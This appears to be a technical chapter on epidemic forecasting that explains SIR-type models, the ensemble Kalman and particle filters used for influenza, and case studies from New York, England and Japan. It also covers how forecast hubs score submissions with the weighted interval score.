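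### Four forecasts for New York

A forecast can contain an unstated assumption about the susceptible share. After New York City's lockdown began in 2020, the New York Times asked modelling groups to forecast the city's COVID-19 deaths. Columbia University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) gave forecasts covering at least four weeks. All four groups predicted that deaths would fall, but IHME predicted a much faster fall.

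Jahedi and Yorke (2020), in *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest*, worked backwards to find out why. They used a simple model that moves a week at a time. If I is the share of people infectious this week, S the share susceptible, and β the average number of contacts per infectious person per week that could pass on the virus, then next week's infectious share is

S × (1 − e^(−βI))

They assumed deaths were proportional to infections, which gave them the relative size of I for each week of each forecast. For any assumed ratio of infectious to susceptible people in the first week, they could then solve for the weekly β that reproduced the forecast exactly. Because contacts should not change much in the middle of a lockdown, they chose the ratio for each group that kept β closest to constant.

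| Forecast | Infectious people per susceptible person in the first week |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 0.06 |
| MIT | 0.06 |
| Columbia | 0.14 |
| IHME | 1.61 |

To reproduce IHME's forecast, the simple model has to start with more infectious people than susceptible ones. If the ratio of infectious to susceptible people is 1.61 and the weekly contact rate is 2, deaths fall by 56% in the first week and 83% in the second, because hardly anyone is left to infect. With the Los Alamos ratio and a contact rate of 0.8, they fall by a little over a quarter each week. So the IHME forecast fell fastest even though the contact rate used to reproduce it was higher than for the other three.

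Jahedi and Yorke also give another explanation, that the contact rate in the IHME forecast might have dropped to nearly zero, which would end any outbreak. The deaths alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations, and IHME may have assumed neither. According to Sudhakar and colleagues, IHME's first model, from the spring of 2020, fitted a curve to deaths and had no susceptible group. If the forecast came from that model, the ratio of 1.61 follows from the fitted curve, and IHME need not have chosen it.

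New York had over 185,000 confirmed cases by May, and antibody surveys suggested that these were less than 9% of all infections. That implies over 2 million infections, about a quarter of the city, so most New Yorkers were still susceptible. Someone who knew this could have doubted the predicted steep fall before the deaths were reported.

### England in December 2021

England's Omicron wave should have been about as easy to forecast as a COVID-19 wave could be. Modellers had nearly two years of practice, working models and national data on tests, admissions and deaths. They could also track Omicron early, because a common laboratory test detected one gene in Delta, the previous variant, but not in Omicron. The test results showed that Omicron's growth rate was about 0.4 a day higher than Delta's. Delta infections were roughly steady, so Omicron infections were doubling about every two days.

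Modellers at the University of Warwick presented projections to the government's scientific advisers on December 16 and 23. Their model split the SEIR groups by age, vaccination and variant. These are some of their projections for the peak in daily hospital admissions:

| Date | Severity compared with Delta | Restrictions | Peak admissions per day (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 16 | Same | Limited | 25,000 (17,000–43,000) |
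| December 16 | 20% | Strict | 1,500 (590–3,700) |
| December 23 | 50% | Similar to those in force | 13,600 (9,300–21,300) |
| December 23 | 50% | Short, strict lockdown | 1,850 (1,200–3,200) |

Keeling and Dyson compared the December 23 scenarios with the outcome and found that some came close to the real peak and others were far too high. The projection for restrictions like those the government actually imposed was badly wrong. It would be generous to call this a successful forecast, since nobody could have said in December which scenario to believe. But the modellers presented a range of scenarios rather than a single prediction, and that range did warn ministers that a very large wave was possible.

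Part of the error came from parameters that the early data could not determine. In the absence of other evidence, modellers assumed that people with Omicron were infectious for about as long as people with Delta. With growth this fast, that implied a very high R0 and therefore a huge peak. The model's later estimates of the latent and infectious periods were somewhat shorter than assumed, though other studies disagree. Severity was also uncertain. In late December, one estimate from South Africa put the risk of hospital admission at 20% of Delta's, while one from British data put it at 65–89%. The final estimate was 49%.

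But β also changed. In all seven health service regions, Omicron's growth advantage fell from about 0.4 to about 0.2 a day around December 13. The shared date points to a national change in behaviour, because London's wave was more than two days ahead of the rest of the country and growing immunity alone should have lowered the advantage there earlier. The government had asked people to work from home and wear masks from December 8, people were testing themselves more before seeing relatives, and schools were about to close for Christmas. Keeling and Dyson cannot say how much each contributed.

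The Warwick group's model estimates that transmission, leaving immunity aside, fell from about 65% of its pre-pandemic level to about 35% at its lowest. In December the group had considered three strengths of lockdown, and the middle one cut transmission to 38%. Changes in public behaviour had roughly the same effect without a lockdown. With the final estimates for Omicron but no such change in behaviour, the model gives a peak of around 27,000 hospital admissions a day. Faster booster vaccination also helped, as doses rose from about 286,000 a day in November to a peak of more than 850,000 in December.

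Keeling and Dyson then refitted the model every five days from December 7 to January 16, assuming each day's data were available immediately. Using data up to mid-December and assuming Omicron differed from Delta only in transmission, the model projected a peak above 20,000 admissions a day and infections in more than half the population. This version matched admissions well until early January, so a forecaster would have had no reason to doubt its projected peak.

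The version that estimated all of Omicron's characteristics did better, and its forecast peak fell as data accumulated. Most of its projections captured the true peak only with data up to January 11, when the estimated risk of hospital admission dropped. All of them captured it with data up to January 16, but admissions had already started to fall by then. In practice the forecasts would have come even later, because the regular data feeds stopped for Christmas from December 18 to January 5.

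## Seasonal influenza in the United States: correcting the model every week

Keeling and Dyson refitted the model every five days to update their forecasts of England's Omicron wave. An SIR model cannot use new data any other way, because β, γ and the starting numbers determine every later day of the epidemic. A surprising count on day 40 does not change the forecast until someone refits the model.

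Refitting responds slowly to a change in growth because each new count is one point among many. Suppose influenza cases grow by 30% a week for ten weeks, then by only 10% in the eleventh. A forecaster who assumes steady growth and fits a straight line to the logarithms of all twelve counts will estimate growth of 29.2% a week. A second week of 10% growth lowers the estimate only to 28.0%. Dropping the older weeks helps, as the Ebola Forecasting Challenge showed, but an estimate fitted to three or four noisy counts can vary widely from week to week.

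Fitting one set of parameters to a whole influenza season can give the wrong number of peaks. Arizona's 2010–11 season had two, as an outbreak of one strain followed an outbreak of another. *Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting of Influenza* (Yang, Karspeck and Shaman, 2014) applied six methods to the same influenza model and weekly data. Two methods looked for parameter values that fit the whole record, and both produced a single peak between the two real ones. The other four adjusted the parameters every week and reproduced both peaks, some more closely than others.

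### A method from weather forecasting

Data assimilation means correcting a running model's state and parameters each time a new observation arrives. Weather forecasters depend on it because small, unmeasured features of the atmosphere can grow into large forecast errors. *Google and the flu*, an account from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, describes how it came to be used for influenza. Jeffrey Shaman wanted to build a predictive model of the disease, and Alicia Karspeck, who worked on climate, suggested the ensemble Kalman filter, a data assimilation method that meteorologists had adopted in the 1990s. They published their forecasting system in 2012.

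Their model is an SIRS model, in which people eventually lose their immunity. Pei and Shaman (2017), in *Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks*, write it as

dS/dt = (N − S − I)/L − β(t)SI/N − α

dI/dt = β(t)SI/N − I/D + α

Here S and I are numbers of people, N is the population, L is the average time that immunity lasts, and D is the average infectious period, 1/γ. The small constant α brings in one infection from outside every ten days. β changes with the weather, because humidity affects how well the influenza virus survives and spreads:

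R0(t) = β(t)D = R0min + (R0max − R0min) e^(−180q(t))

where q is the mass of water vapour per unit mass of air. If R0max is 3.79 and R0min is 0.97, values that Yang and colleagues used for a test epidemic, R0 is about 2.6 in air with 3 grams of water vapour per kilogram, as on a dry winter day, and about 1.3 in summer air with 12 grams.

Including humidity in the model improved forecasts only slightly. In *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast* (2017), Shaman, Kandula and colleagues forecast ten past seasons in 95 cities and found that including it made 3.8% more of the peak-week forecasts accurate at one to four weeks' lead. The usual humidity for the time of year generally worked better than the humidity measured on the day.

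The forecaster supplies ranges for the parameters instead of single values. In Shaman and Karspeck's system, the ranges are 2 to 10 years for the duration of immunity, 2 to 7 days for the infectious period, 1.3 to 4 for R0max, and 0.8 to 1.3 for R0min.

### One week's correction

At the start of the season, a computer draws a few hundred combinations of parameters and starting numbers from these ranges. Each combination starts one copy of the model, and the copies together form the ensemble. Each copy then simulates one week independently.

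Suppose the copies predict 200 new cases on average, with a variance of 900, so that a typical copy is about 30 cases from the average. The week's surveillance figure then comes in at 260. The forecaster has to decide how noisy that figure is, and in this example its variance is also 900. The filter moves the average part of the way towards the observation:

corrected average = predicted + K × (observed − predicted)

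K = ensemble variance / (ensemble variance + observation variance)

K is the Kalman gain. With equal variances, K is 0.5 and the corrected average is 200 + 0.5 × 60 = 230. If the observation variance were 2,700, K would be 0.25 and the corrected average 215. If it were 100, K would be 0.9 and the corrected average 254, close to the observed value.

The ensemble's variance also shrinks, to (1 − K) × 900 = 450. Shaman and Karspeck chose the ensemble adjustment Kalman filter, which moves each copy by a fixed rule so that the ensemble's new average and variance exactly match the calculated values. In the example, each copy's distance from the average is multiplied by √0.5, or about 0.71, so a copy that predicted 240 moves to 258 and one that predicted 170 moves to 209. The ordinary ensemble Kalman filter instead compares each copy with the observation plus random noise.

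Nobody observes the number of susceptible people, but the filter corrects that too. Copies with more susceptible people tend to predict more cases, so a figure above the forecast suggests that the susceptible group is larger than the average copy assumed. The size of the correction depends on how the two quantities vary together across the ensemble:

change in S = (covariance of S and cases / variance of cases) × change in cases

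If the covariance is 18,000, each additional case goes with 18,000/900 = 20 additional susceptible people. Raising the average from 200 to 230 cases therefore raises the average number of susceptible people across the copies by 600. The same formula adjusts the infectious period, the duration of immunity, R0max and R0min.

The computer runs the corrected copies forward another week, then corrects them again. To make a forecast, it runs every copy to the end of the season without further corrections. The forecast peak is the week that the most copies predict, and the spread of their predictions indicates how much to trust it.

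This changes what a forecaster needs in advance, but the ambiguity that made New York's Omicron wave so hard to interpret remains. A case count of 260 could result from more susceptible people, a higher R0 or a longer infectious period. The filter divides the correction among these three quantities according to their covariances in the ensemble, which at first come from the ranges the forecaster chose. The ensemble carries many combinations of values forward, so the forecaster does not have to choose one while several still fit the data.

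### The 2012–13 season

Shaman and Karspeck first tested the system on past winters in New York City. According to the review *Application progress of ensemble forecast technology in influenza forecast*, it generally predicted the peak accurately about seven weeks in advance for the seasons from 2003 to 2008.

A test on past seasons lets the forecaster adjust the system until it works, so forecasting the following winter's season as it happened was a harder test. *Real-Time Influenza Forecasts during the 2012–2013 Season* (Shaman, Karspeck and colleagues, 2013) reports weekly forecasts for 108 American cities. *Week 49 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch, 2012) recorded the December 14 forecasts while the season was still under way.

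For each city and week they ran 150 separate ensembles of 200 copies, and counted an ensemble as accurate if its peak fell within a week of the observed one. These are the shares that were accurate:

| Forecast made | Data up to | All 108 cities | New York | Los Angeles | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 30 | November 24 | 18.5% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| December 14 | December 8 | 32.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
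| December 28 | December 22 | 56.7% | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| January 4 | December 29 | 63.1% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| January 18 | January 12 | 66.3% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| February 8 | February 2 | 73.9% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Influenza peaked in most cities between January 6 and 26, so the system reached its 63% accuracy on January 4 before most of the peaks. Some forecasts were reliable up to nine weeks ahead. From December 14 onwards, the system significantly outperformed predictions based on the timing of past seasons, and on January 4 it had nearly twice as many accurate forecasts as the best of those predictions.

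This average includes cities where the system worked from the start and cities where it never did. Dallas, Houston, Phoenix and New Orleans, like Chicago, scored 0% every week. New data did not always help. In Washington, D.C., accuracy rose to 72% on January 4 and dropped to 4% a week later.

The spread of the ensemble gave some warning of this. Shaman and colleagues made forecasts for seven earlier seasons, calculated how often those with a given spread had been right, and used the results to attach a probability to each new forecast. These probabilities were fairly reliable across the whole country but much less so for single cities. Agreement between consecutive forecasts is another clue to reliability, and *Improved Discrimination of Influenza Forecast Accuracy Using Consecutive Predictions* tests it. The paper shows that in the winter of 2014–15 the forecasts for Cary, North Carolina,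 drifted considerably from week to week, while those for Indianapolis stayed similar.

The bigger problem in 2012–13 was the data. The system took Google Flu Trends' estimates of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, which were based on internet searches, and multiplied them by the share of patients in the region who tested positive for influenza. In January 2013 Google's estimates rose far too high, possibly because heavy news coverage led more people to search. In the first five weeks of the year, regional estimates based on Google's figures were 2.2 times those based on the CDC's reports from clinics. In nine of the ten federal health regions, the CDC-based series peaked in the last week of December and the Google-based series peaked one to four weeks later.

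Accuracy in the table therefore means agreement with a curve that was probably wrong about the peak in many cities. A hospital that trusted an "accurate" forecast might have prepared for a peak that had already passed. Shaman and colleagues acknowledge that the target may not represent reality well. They also ran regional forecasts on the CDC's figures, some of them after the fact, and between 59.5% and 90% were accurate, depending on the week. The filter worked as intended on Google's data, but it corrects a model towards whatever figures it receives, including wrong ones.

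The filter did not correct a scaling factor that converted the share of patients with influenza into infections in the whole population. This factor works much like a reporting fraction. Factors from 2 to 15 had worked well on past seasons. During the winter, the circulating influenza seemed unusually severe, so Shaman and colleagues concentrated on a factor of 2.5, which the published results use. Even with this factor, the scaled figures for 17 cities implied more infections over the season than there were people in the model. No correction to β or the susceptible group could make the model reproduce those figures, which helps to explain why about a quarter of the forecasts still had the wrong peak in February.

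### Late and revised figures

The test results the system needed came out six days after each week ended. On December 28 the newest data ran to December 22, so a forecast of a peak "one week ahead" referred to the week of December 23–29, which was almost over.

Agencies also revise their figures as late reports arrive. Reich, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting*, compared real-time forecasts by five research groups and identified the accuracy of the data available at the time as a major obstacle. A modeller who refits from scratch can use the revised counts, but a filter has already adjusted every copy of the model to fit the old figure, so the forecaster has to go back to that week and run it again. *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends* notes that search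 data, unlike hospitalisation rates, do not change after release. Google stopped publishing Flu Trends in 2015, but researchers can still obtain the underlying search figures.

The filter partly allows for bad data through the observation variance. Pei and Shaman set this variance at 100,000 plus a fifth of the square of the average number of infections per 100,000 people over the previous three weeks. If that average is 3,000, the variance is 1.9 million, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1,400. The formula, which they call heuristic, is a judgement made in advance that determines how quickly the model responds to each later observation.

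### When the ensemble becomes too narrow

Each correction reduces the ensemble's variance, which in the example fell from 900 to 450 in one week. If it eventually fell to 25 while the observation variance stayed at 900, K would be 25/925, or 2.7%, and an observation 60 cases above the forecast would move the average by less than two cases. In this state, which specialists call filter divergence, the ensemble would run almost as if no data were arriving, and its narrow range would make the forecast look very certain.

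A filter can become slow to respond to new data, as refitting can. If it estimates a quantity that never changes, from equally noisy observations and a vague initial estimate, it gives the tenth observation a weight of about a tenth and the thirtieth about a thirtieth, as in an ordinary average. The filter responds to recent data only as long as something keeps the ensemble wide.

The usual remedy is inflation, which artificially widens the ensemble before each correction. Shaman and colleagues multiplied the variance of predicted incidence by 1.02 every week, and Pei and Shaman report that 2% was enough to eliminate the problem. For a quantity that never changes, this inflation on its own would only keep the weight of the latest observation from falling below about 2%.

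The epidemic's own growth causes much of the widening of the ensemble. *Predictability in process-based ensemble forecast of influenza* (Pei, Cane and Shaman, 2019) reports that errors introduced into the model before the peak grow exponentially, while errors introduced after it generally stay about the same size. Errors in the model's starting values also grew faster than those caused by random variation in transmission. The growth of errors makes long-range forecasts less accurate, but it also keeps the ensemble wide enough for new data to correct it before the peak. Pei and colleagues calculated which combination of errors in the susceptible and infectious groups would grow fastest, and widened the ensemble in that direction. In forecasts of past outbreaks, this improved predictions of incidence one to four weeks ahead, mainly around and after the peak.

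Another error comes from the covariance formula, which assumes that a change in cases implies a proportionate change in the susceptible group. In the SIRS equations the relationship is curved. Pei and Shaman therefore changed the susceptible number slightly in each copy of the model, ran the copies forward, and recorded how much the predicted cases changed. They used this curve to estimate the likely error in the susceptible number from the error in the predicted cases, and did the same for R0max. For past seasons in 95 cities, forecasts of the peak week improved most at leads of two to six weeks.

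### Particle filters

A particle filter also runs many copies of the model, but it weights them instead of moving them towards the observation. Each copy's weight depends on how probable the observation would be if that copy were right, and the filter then draws a new set of copies in proportion to the weights. With an observation of 260 and a variance of 900, a copy that predicted 250 gets about 85 times the weight of a copy that predicted 170. The method suits epidemics because it does not need to assume that the predictions follow a bell curve or that relationships are straight lines.

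The particle filter's weakness is that the weights soon become very unequal. After two weeks like that one, the better copy would have over 7,000 times the weight of the other, and a few copies can end up representing the whole ensemble. Particle filters therefore need many more copies than ensemble filters. Yang and colleagues used 10,000 for the particle filters and 300 for the ensemble filters.

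The particle filters needed more computing and were modestly better at predicting upcoming peaks. In forecasts of seven past seasons, 57% of their predictions of a peak one to four weeks ahead were accurate, against 49% for the ensemble filters. For peaks that the model placed two to six weeks in the past, the ensemble filters were more accurate, at 69% against 60%, which matters because hospitals also need to know when the worst is over.

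With either kind of filter, the fitted parameters stop being reliable measurements of the disease. Yang and colleagues explain that an estimated infectious period may change because a new strain has arrived, because people with worse symptoms see a doctor more often, or because news coverage has changed what people search for. Letting the parameters change allowed the filters to follow Arizona's two peaks, but a forecaster who used the resulting infectious period in another model would carry over all of those errors.

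### Japan's H1N1 epidemic of 2009

Weekly updating cannot add information that is not yet in the data. Nishiura (2011), in *Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model*, shows this with the 2009 influenza pandemic in Japan. The model predicts each week's cases from the previous week's observed cases. Its only two unknowns are the initial reproduction number and the number of people susceptible at the start. Nishiura fixed the time between one infection and the next at 2.7 days, a value from contact tracing in the Netherlands.

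| Data up to | Initial reproduction number | Susceptible at the start | Average error per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before the peak | 1.14 | 11.3 billion | 66 million cases |
| Three weeks before the peak | 1.18 | 39 million | 190,000 cases |
| The peak | 1.15 | 75 million | 60,000 cases |
| Three weeks after the peak | 1.15 | 72 million | 60,000 cases |
| The whole epidemic | 1.13 | 83 million | 50,000 cases |

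The estimated reproduction number was nearly right from the first row. But six weeks before the peak, growth had hardly begun to slow, so the model estimated that Japan had more susceptible people than the population of the world. It predicted a peak of at least 230 million cases a week, though Japan had only about 120 million people.

Three weeks later the error was 350 times smaller, but the forecast was now too low. The estimates in the second row imply about 11 million total cases, but Japan had an estimated 20 million. (The paper's table lists 57 million, which does not follow from those estimates.) The observed counts fell within the forecast's range only at the peak.

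Nishiura removed most of the early error by capping the number of susceptible people in the model at Japan's population, which was known in advance. This cut the average weekly error six weeks before the peak from 66 million cases to about 300,000. Fixing the susceptible number at 83 million cut the error to about 126,000, but the 83 million figure came from the complete epidemic, so nobody could have used it at the time. Antibody surveys early in an outbreak could provide a similar estimate.

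### A transmission rate that keeps moving

In Shaman and Karspeck's model β varies only with humidity, although the weekly corrections to R0max and R0min shift it indirectly. Newer methods treat β itself as something that drifts, since people's behaviour and public restrictions change it in ways nobody can schedule. In Temfack and Wyse (2025), *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*, an SEIR model lets the logarithm of β take a random step each day:

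log β tomorrow = log β today + ν × a random number

The random number comes from a standard normal distribution, and ν controls how fast β can change. If cases fall below the prediction, the filter can lower β without altering the rest of the epidemic's history. The model then follows a wave through a lockdown or a school holiday without the modeller having to enter the date.

Temfack and Wyse estimate β alongside the latent period, the infectious period and ν. They start with 1,000 sets of the fixed parameters, run 200 copies of the model with each, and reweight each set daily by how well its copies predicted the new count. Earlier versions of this scheme used a particle filter for the copies. Temfack and Wyse replaced it with an ensemble Kalman filter, which cut computing time in three simulated epidemics by factors of 4.9, 6.1 and 6.9. In the first simulation, a desktop computer needed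 about 8 minutes instead of 38. The two versions recovered the true β about equally well, although the faster one relies on a bell-curve approximation and would not become exact even with unlimited copies.

The simulated epidemics were easier than real ones because the filter had an almost exact figure for the size of the susceptible population, every case appeared in the data, and the prior for the starting β was narrow and centred on or very near the true value. Letting β vary also makes it even harder to separate transmission from reporting, because a fall in reported cases could mean less transmission, less testing or both. Temfack and Wyse therefore recommend taking the reporting fraction from expert knowledge. They also had to use a tighter prior for the removal rate in the simulation with repeated waves than in the other two. Estimating β every day thus requires more outside information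 about the other parameters.

A filter can estimate β up to today, but a forecast also needs its value next month. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) gives each age group its own changing transmission parameter and, as is usual, holds each one at its latest estimates after the data end. The forecast's range then includes chance and the uncertainty in the current estimates, but not future changes in behavior.

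The alternative is to let β keep taking random steps. Suppose the epidemic is level, with β and γ both 0.2 per day and nearly everyone susceptible. If ν is 0.05, β typically changes by about 5% a day, and after four weeks its 95% range runs from 0.12 to 0.34. Cases could then be shrinking by about 8% a day or growing by about 14%. That range better reflects what the forecaster knows, but it's of little use to a hospital deciding how many beds to open. To narrow it, the forecaster needs information that isn't in the case counts, such as the date of a school holiday or a planned restriction, and an estimate of how much either will change β.

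## Forecasting competitions: compartmental models against models that need no transmission parameters

Shaman and Karspeck's influenza filter still needs ranges for the infectious period, the duration of immunity and R0 before the season starts. Statistical models need none of these because they don't model transmission. They have no β, γ or susceptible group, and predict next month's hospital admissions from the last few weeks and earlier winters. If the epidemic equations improve forecasts, compartmental models should beat statistical ones when both forecast the same numbers on the same day. Since 2013, health agencies have run competitions that allow roughly this comparison.

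### How a forecast hub works

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams on a fixed schedule and in a fixed format, before anyone knows the outcome. The best known in the United States is the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC coordinates. According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), the hub's teams forecast new COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. For each place and week, a team gives 23 quantiles, which are the values it thinks admissions have a 1%, 2.5%, 5% and so on up to 99% chance of staying below. Each team therefore submits 4,784 numbers a week.

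The organisers then combine the submissions into an ensemble, which here means a mix of different teams' models, not the many copies of one model that a filter uses. The CDC's influenza competition, FluSight, takes the median of the submissions, so one absurd forecast does little damage. If three teams put the middle of their forecasts at 8,000, 10,000 and 15,000 admissions, the ensemble's middle value is 10,000, and it would still be 10,000 if the third team had put 50,000. In one week of the last influenza season, 29 groups supplied 37 usable forecasts, according to the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026).

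### The weighted interval score

Hubs score forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which works like an error, so lower is better. The quantiles pair up into prediction intervals. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, for example, are the ends of the 95% interval. For an interval meant to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

(α/2) × width + distance by which the outcome falls outside

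and with K intervals

WIS = (½ × |outcome − median| + sum of the penalties) / (K + ½)

Suppose a team forecasts a median of 1,000 admissions, with a 50% interval of 900 to 1,100 and a 95% interval of 700 to 1,400, and hospitals report 1,200. The median was 200 too low, and half of that error, 100, counts toward the score. The 50% interval is 200 wide and missed by 100, so it adds 0.25 × 200 + 100 = 150. The 95% interval contained the outcome, so it adds 0.025 × 700 = 17.5. The total is 267.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a weighted interval score (WIS) of 107.

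A second team also forecasts 1,000 but gives much narrower intervals of 980 to 1,020 and 950 to 1,050. A third forecast, the baseline, repeats last week's figure of 900, with intervals of 800 to 1,000 and 600 to 1,200.

| Forecast | WIS if 1,000 are admitted | WIS if 1,200 are admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Wide intervals | 27 | 107 |
| Narrow intervals | 5 | 177 |
| Last week's figure | 46 | 166 |

WIS rewards narrow intervals but penalizes them when they miss the outcome. Raising the top of the 95% interval by one admission adds 0.025 to the penalty and removes 1 whenever the outcome lies above the interval, so it improves the expected score if that happens more than 2.5% of the time. A team that wants a good score therefore has to state its real uncertainty. If a team gave a single number with no spread, its WIS would equal its absolute error.

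The relative WIS is a model's WIS divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. When 1,200 people are admitted, the wide forecast scores 0.64 and the narrow one 1.07. The WIS grows with the counts, so an average across states and weeks depends mostly on large states and the weeks around the peak.

For much of a season admissions change slowly, and a model that treats every small fluctuation as a trend does worse than a baseline that carries last week's figure forward. The baseline is easy to beat when admissions are growing by 30% a week, because four weeks later the true figure is nearly three times as high. In the winter of 2021–22 only 6 of 23 influenza models beat the baseline across weeks and locations, and a year later 12 of 18 did, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024).

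### The first years of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The hub opened in April 2020. Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated its forecasts of deaths up to October 2021 in a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Two-thirds of the 27 models whose teams had submitted regularly did better than the baseline. Errors were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate forecast, while the individual models' skill varied widely with the place, the date and the horizon.

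Aygün and colleagues list three kinds of model among the leading individual models by the winter of 2024–25: an autoregressive model (which predicts next week from a weighted sum of recent weeks), a machine-learning model, and one built on a renewal equation. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group scored that season's forecasts in its *season summary 2025*. For COVID-19, the ensemble came first and the autoregressive model second, with a WIS about 7% higher. For influenza, CEPH-Rtrend_fluH, from the same family as the renewal model, had the smallest average error and beat the ensemble by about 5%.

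A renewal equation is a simplified model of transmission in which this week's infections equal the reproduction number times a weighted sum of earlier infections, with weights that reflect how long people take to infect others. If half of all transmission happens after one week and half after two, the last two weeks had 1,000 and 800 infections, and each case infects 1.2 people, this week will have 1.2 × (500 + 400) = 1,080. This closely resembles an autoregressive model, but a statistician fitting one estimates every weight from past data, while an epidemiologist using a renewal equation takes the weights from contact tracing and estimates only the reproduction number. The renewal model needs no β, no infectious period as such, and no figure for the susceptible population, but it does need an outside estimate of the time between infections.

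### Influenza in 2025–26

The CDC has run its FluSight forecasting competition every winter since 2013–14, apart from 2020–21, when there was little influenza. *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) gives the most recent results. Thirty-four teams used 53 models to forecast weekly hospital admissions for the country, the 50 states and Washington, D.C., between November and May. The CDC ranked the 39 models with enough forecasts, and the FluSight ensemble came seventh. It was one of only 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, a stricter test than beating it on average.

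Admissions began to climb in mid-November, peaked in the week ending December 27 at more than 40,000, and then fell. The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals both missed the late-December rise and the mid-January fall. In 2023–24 its 50% interval also missed the November rise and the January fall, according to the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. Taking the median across models probably makes this worse, because if ten teams forecast the turn and twenty do not, the median falls among the twenty's forecasts. In October 2026 the CDC announced a tool that predicts influenza peaks up to three weeks early, according to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026). The ensemble has lacked this ability, and the current winter will be a fair test of the tool.

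The CDC sorts the models into statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and ensemble. The best evidence on how these types compare is *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten earlier seasons, from 2014–15 to 2024–25 excluding the pandemic gap. It found that no type was consistently the best. Up to 2020, teams forecast doctor visits for influenza-like illness, and statistical models generally did better than both mechanistic and machine-learning ones. Since 2021, teams have forecast hospital admissions, and the types have not differed consistently. The CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year.

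They also found that teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast better, though the association was statistically significant in only four seasons. Experience may improve a team's handling of late reports and holidays, or weak teams may drop out. Either way, whether a model uses the SIR equations seems to matter less than one might expect from the arguments about them.

The ensemble came seventh, but the six models above it were easy to pick only in May, and a health department has to choose in the autumn. The renewal model had the smallest error in 2024–25, and an ensemble of programs written by an AI system ranked first in 2025–26.

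### Germany and the rest of Europe

Results from Germany's hub were similar in 2024–25. Schienle (2026) describes eight models that forecast doctor visits for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Agencies revise these figures after publishing them, so each forecast began with a nowcast, an estimate of what the latest incomplete count would become. The nowcasts worked well, except that some were too high in early January because of the Christmas break.

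Most of the models beat simple benchmarks, and their stated uncertainty was about right overall. But many predicted curves that were too flat and peaked too early, for example in late January when severe infections peaked in mid-February. A hospital manager relying on these forecasts would have been surprised by a fast rise in the United States in December 2025, and one in Germany in January 2025 would have expected the worst to be nearly over. The German ensemble was among the best forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models.

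The European hub RespiCast, which ECDC launched in 2023, collects forecasts of doctor visits in 26 countries. In its first two winters, the ensemble beat the baseline and the individual models in most countries, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025). The ensemble's prediction intervals tended to be too narrow. Delphi found the same fault in the American influenza forecasts, where most teams set their extreme quantiles too close to the middle.

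### What the equations add over four weeks

The city of a million from the first section shows why modelling transmission improves these scores so little. If a forecaster extrapolates growth of 0.2 a day from day 17, four weeks before the peak, the forecast will be about 4% too high after one week and more than five times too high by the peak. The shrinking susceptible group therefore hardly matters at a horizon of one week, and forecasts three or four weeks ahead, when growth is slowing, are a better test of compartmental models.

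The SIR equations contain that slowdown, but a forecaster can use it only by knowing R0 and the susceptible share. A statistical model instead uses data from earlier winters, in which influenza rose for some weeks and then declined, to estimate roughly when and how fast the turn will come. For a disease that comes every year, past epidemic curves can largely substitute for the SIR equations.

*Data Assimilation Substitutes for Biological Complexity in Hybrid Influenza Forecasting Models* tests models that combine epidemic equations with statistical training. Training on past seasons improved accuracy by 22.4%, and adding data on emergency department visits improved it by another 5.3%. Adding biological detail to the equations brought small gains or none, and the emergency department data partly made up for missing detail. A simplified version entered FluSight in 2025–26 and ranked among the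 top performers.

The training was hierarchical. The modellers estimated the parameters of each past season and used the spread between seasons as the prior for the next one. Past seasons supplied the ranges that Shaman and Karspeck had to choose by judgement. This is probably the most useful result in the comparison, because a modeller with data from past seasons can keep the equations without guessing their inputs.

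The number of seasons in the data usually limits such training. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, had effectively two seasons to train on, because the American hospital data start in 2020 and the pandemic distorted the first two seasons too much for them to be usable.

### Neural networks, simulated epidemics and language models

One hybrid trains a neural network to produce curves for the susceptible, infectious and removed groups, penalising it both for missing the data and for breaking the SIR equations. The equation penalty keeps the network from producing impossible epidemics, such as one in which the number of people who have ever caught the disease falls. But the training procedure still has to estimate β and γ. SIR curves with the same early growth rate all satisfy the equations perfectly, so the equation penalty does not distinguish the five-day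 city from the ten-day one.

A second hybrid uses compartmental models to make up for the lack of past seasons, since hospital records cover two winters and a simulator can produce thousands. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, trained a diffusion model, the kind of AI that generates images from noise, partly on epidemics that mechanistic modelling teams had simulated. Someone still had to choose the parameters for the simulations, and if those parameters are all wrong in the same direction, the network will learn the error.

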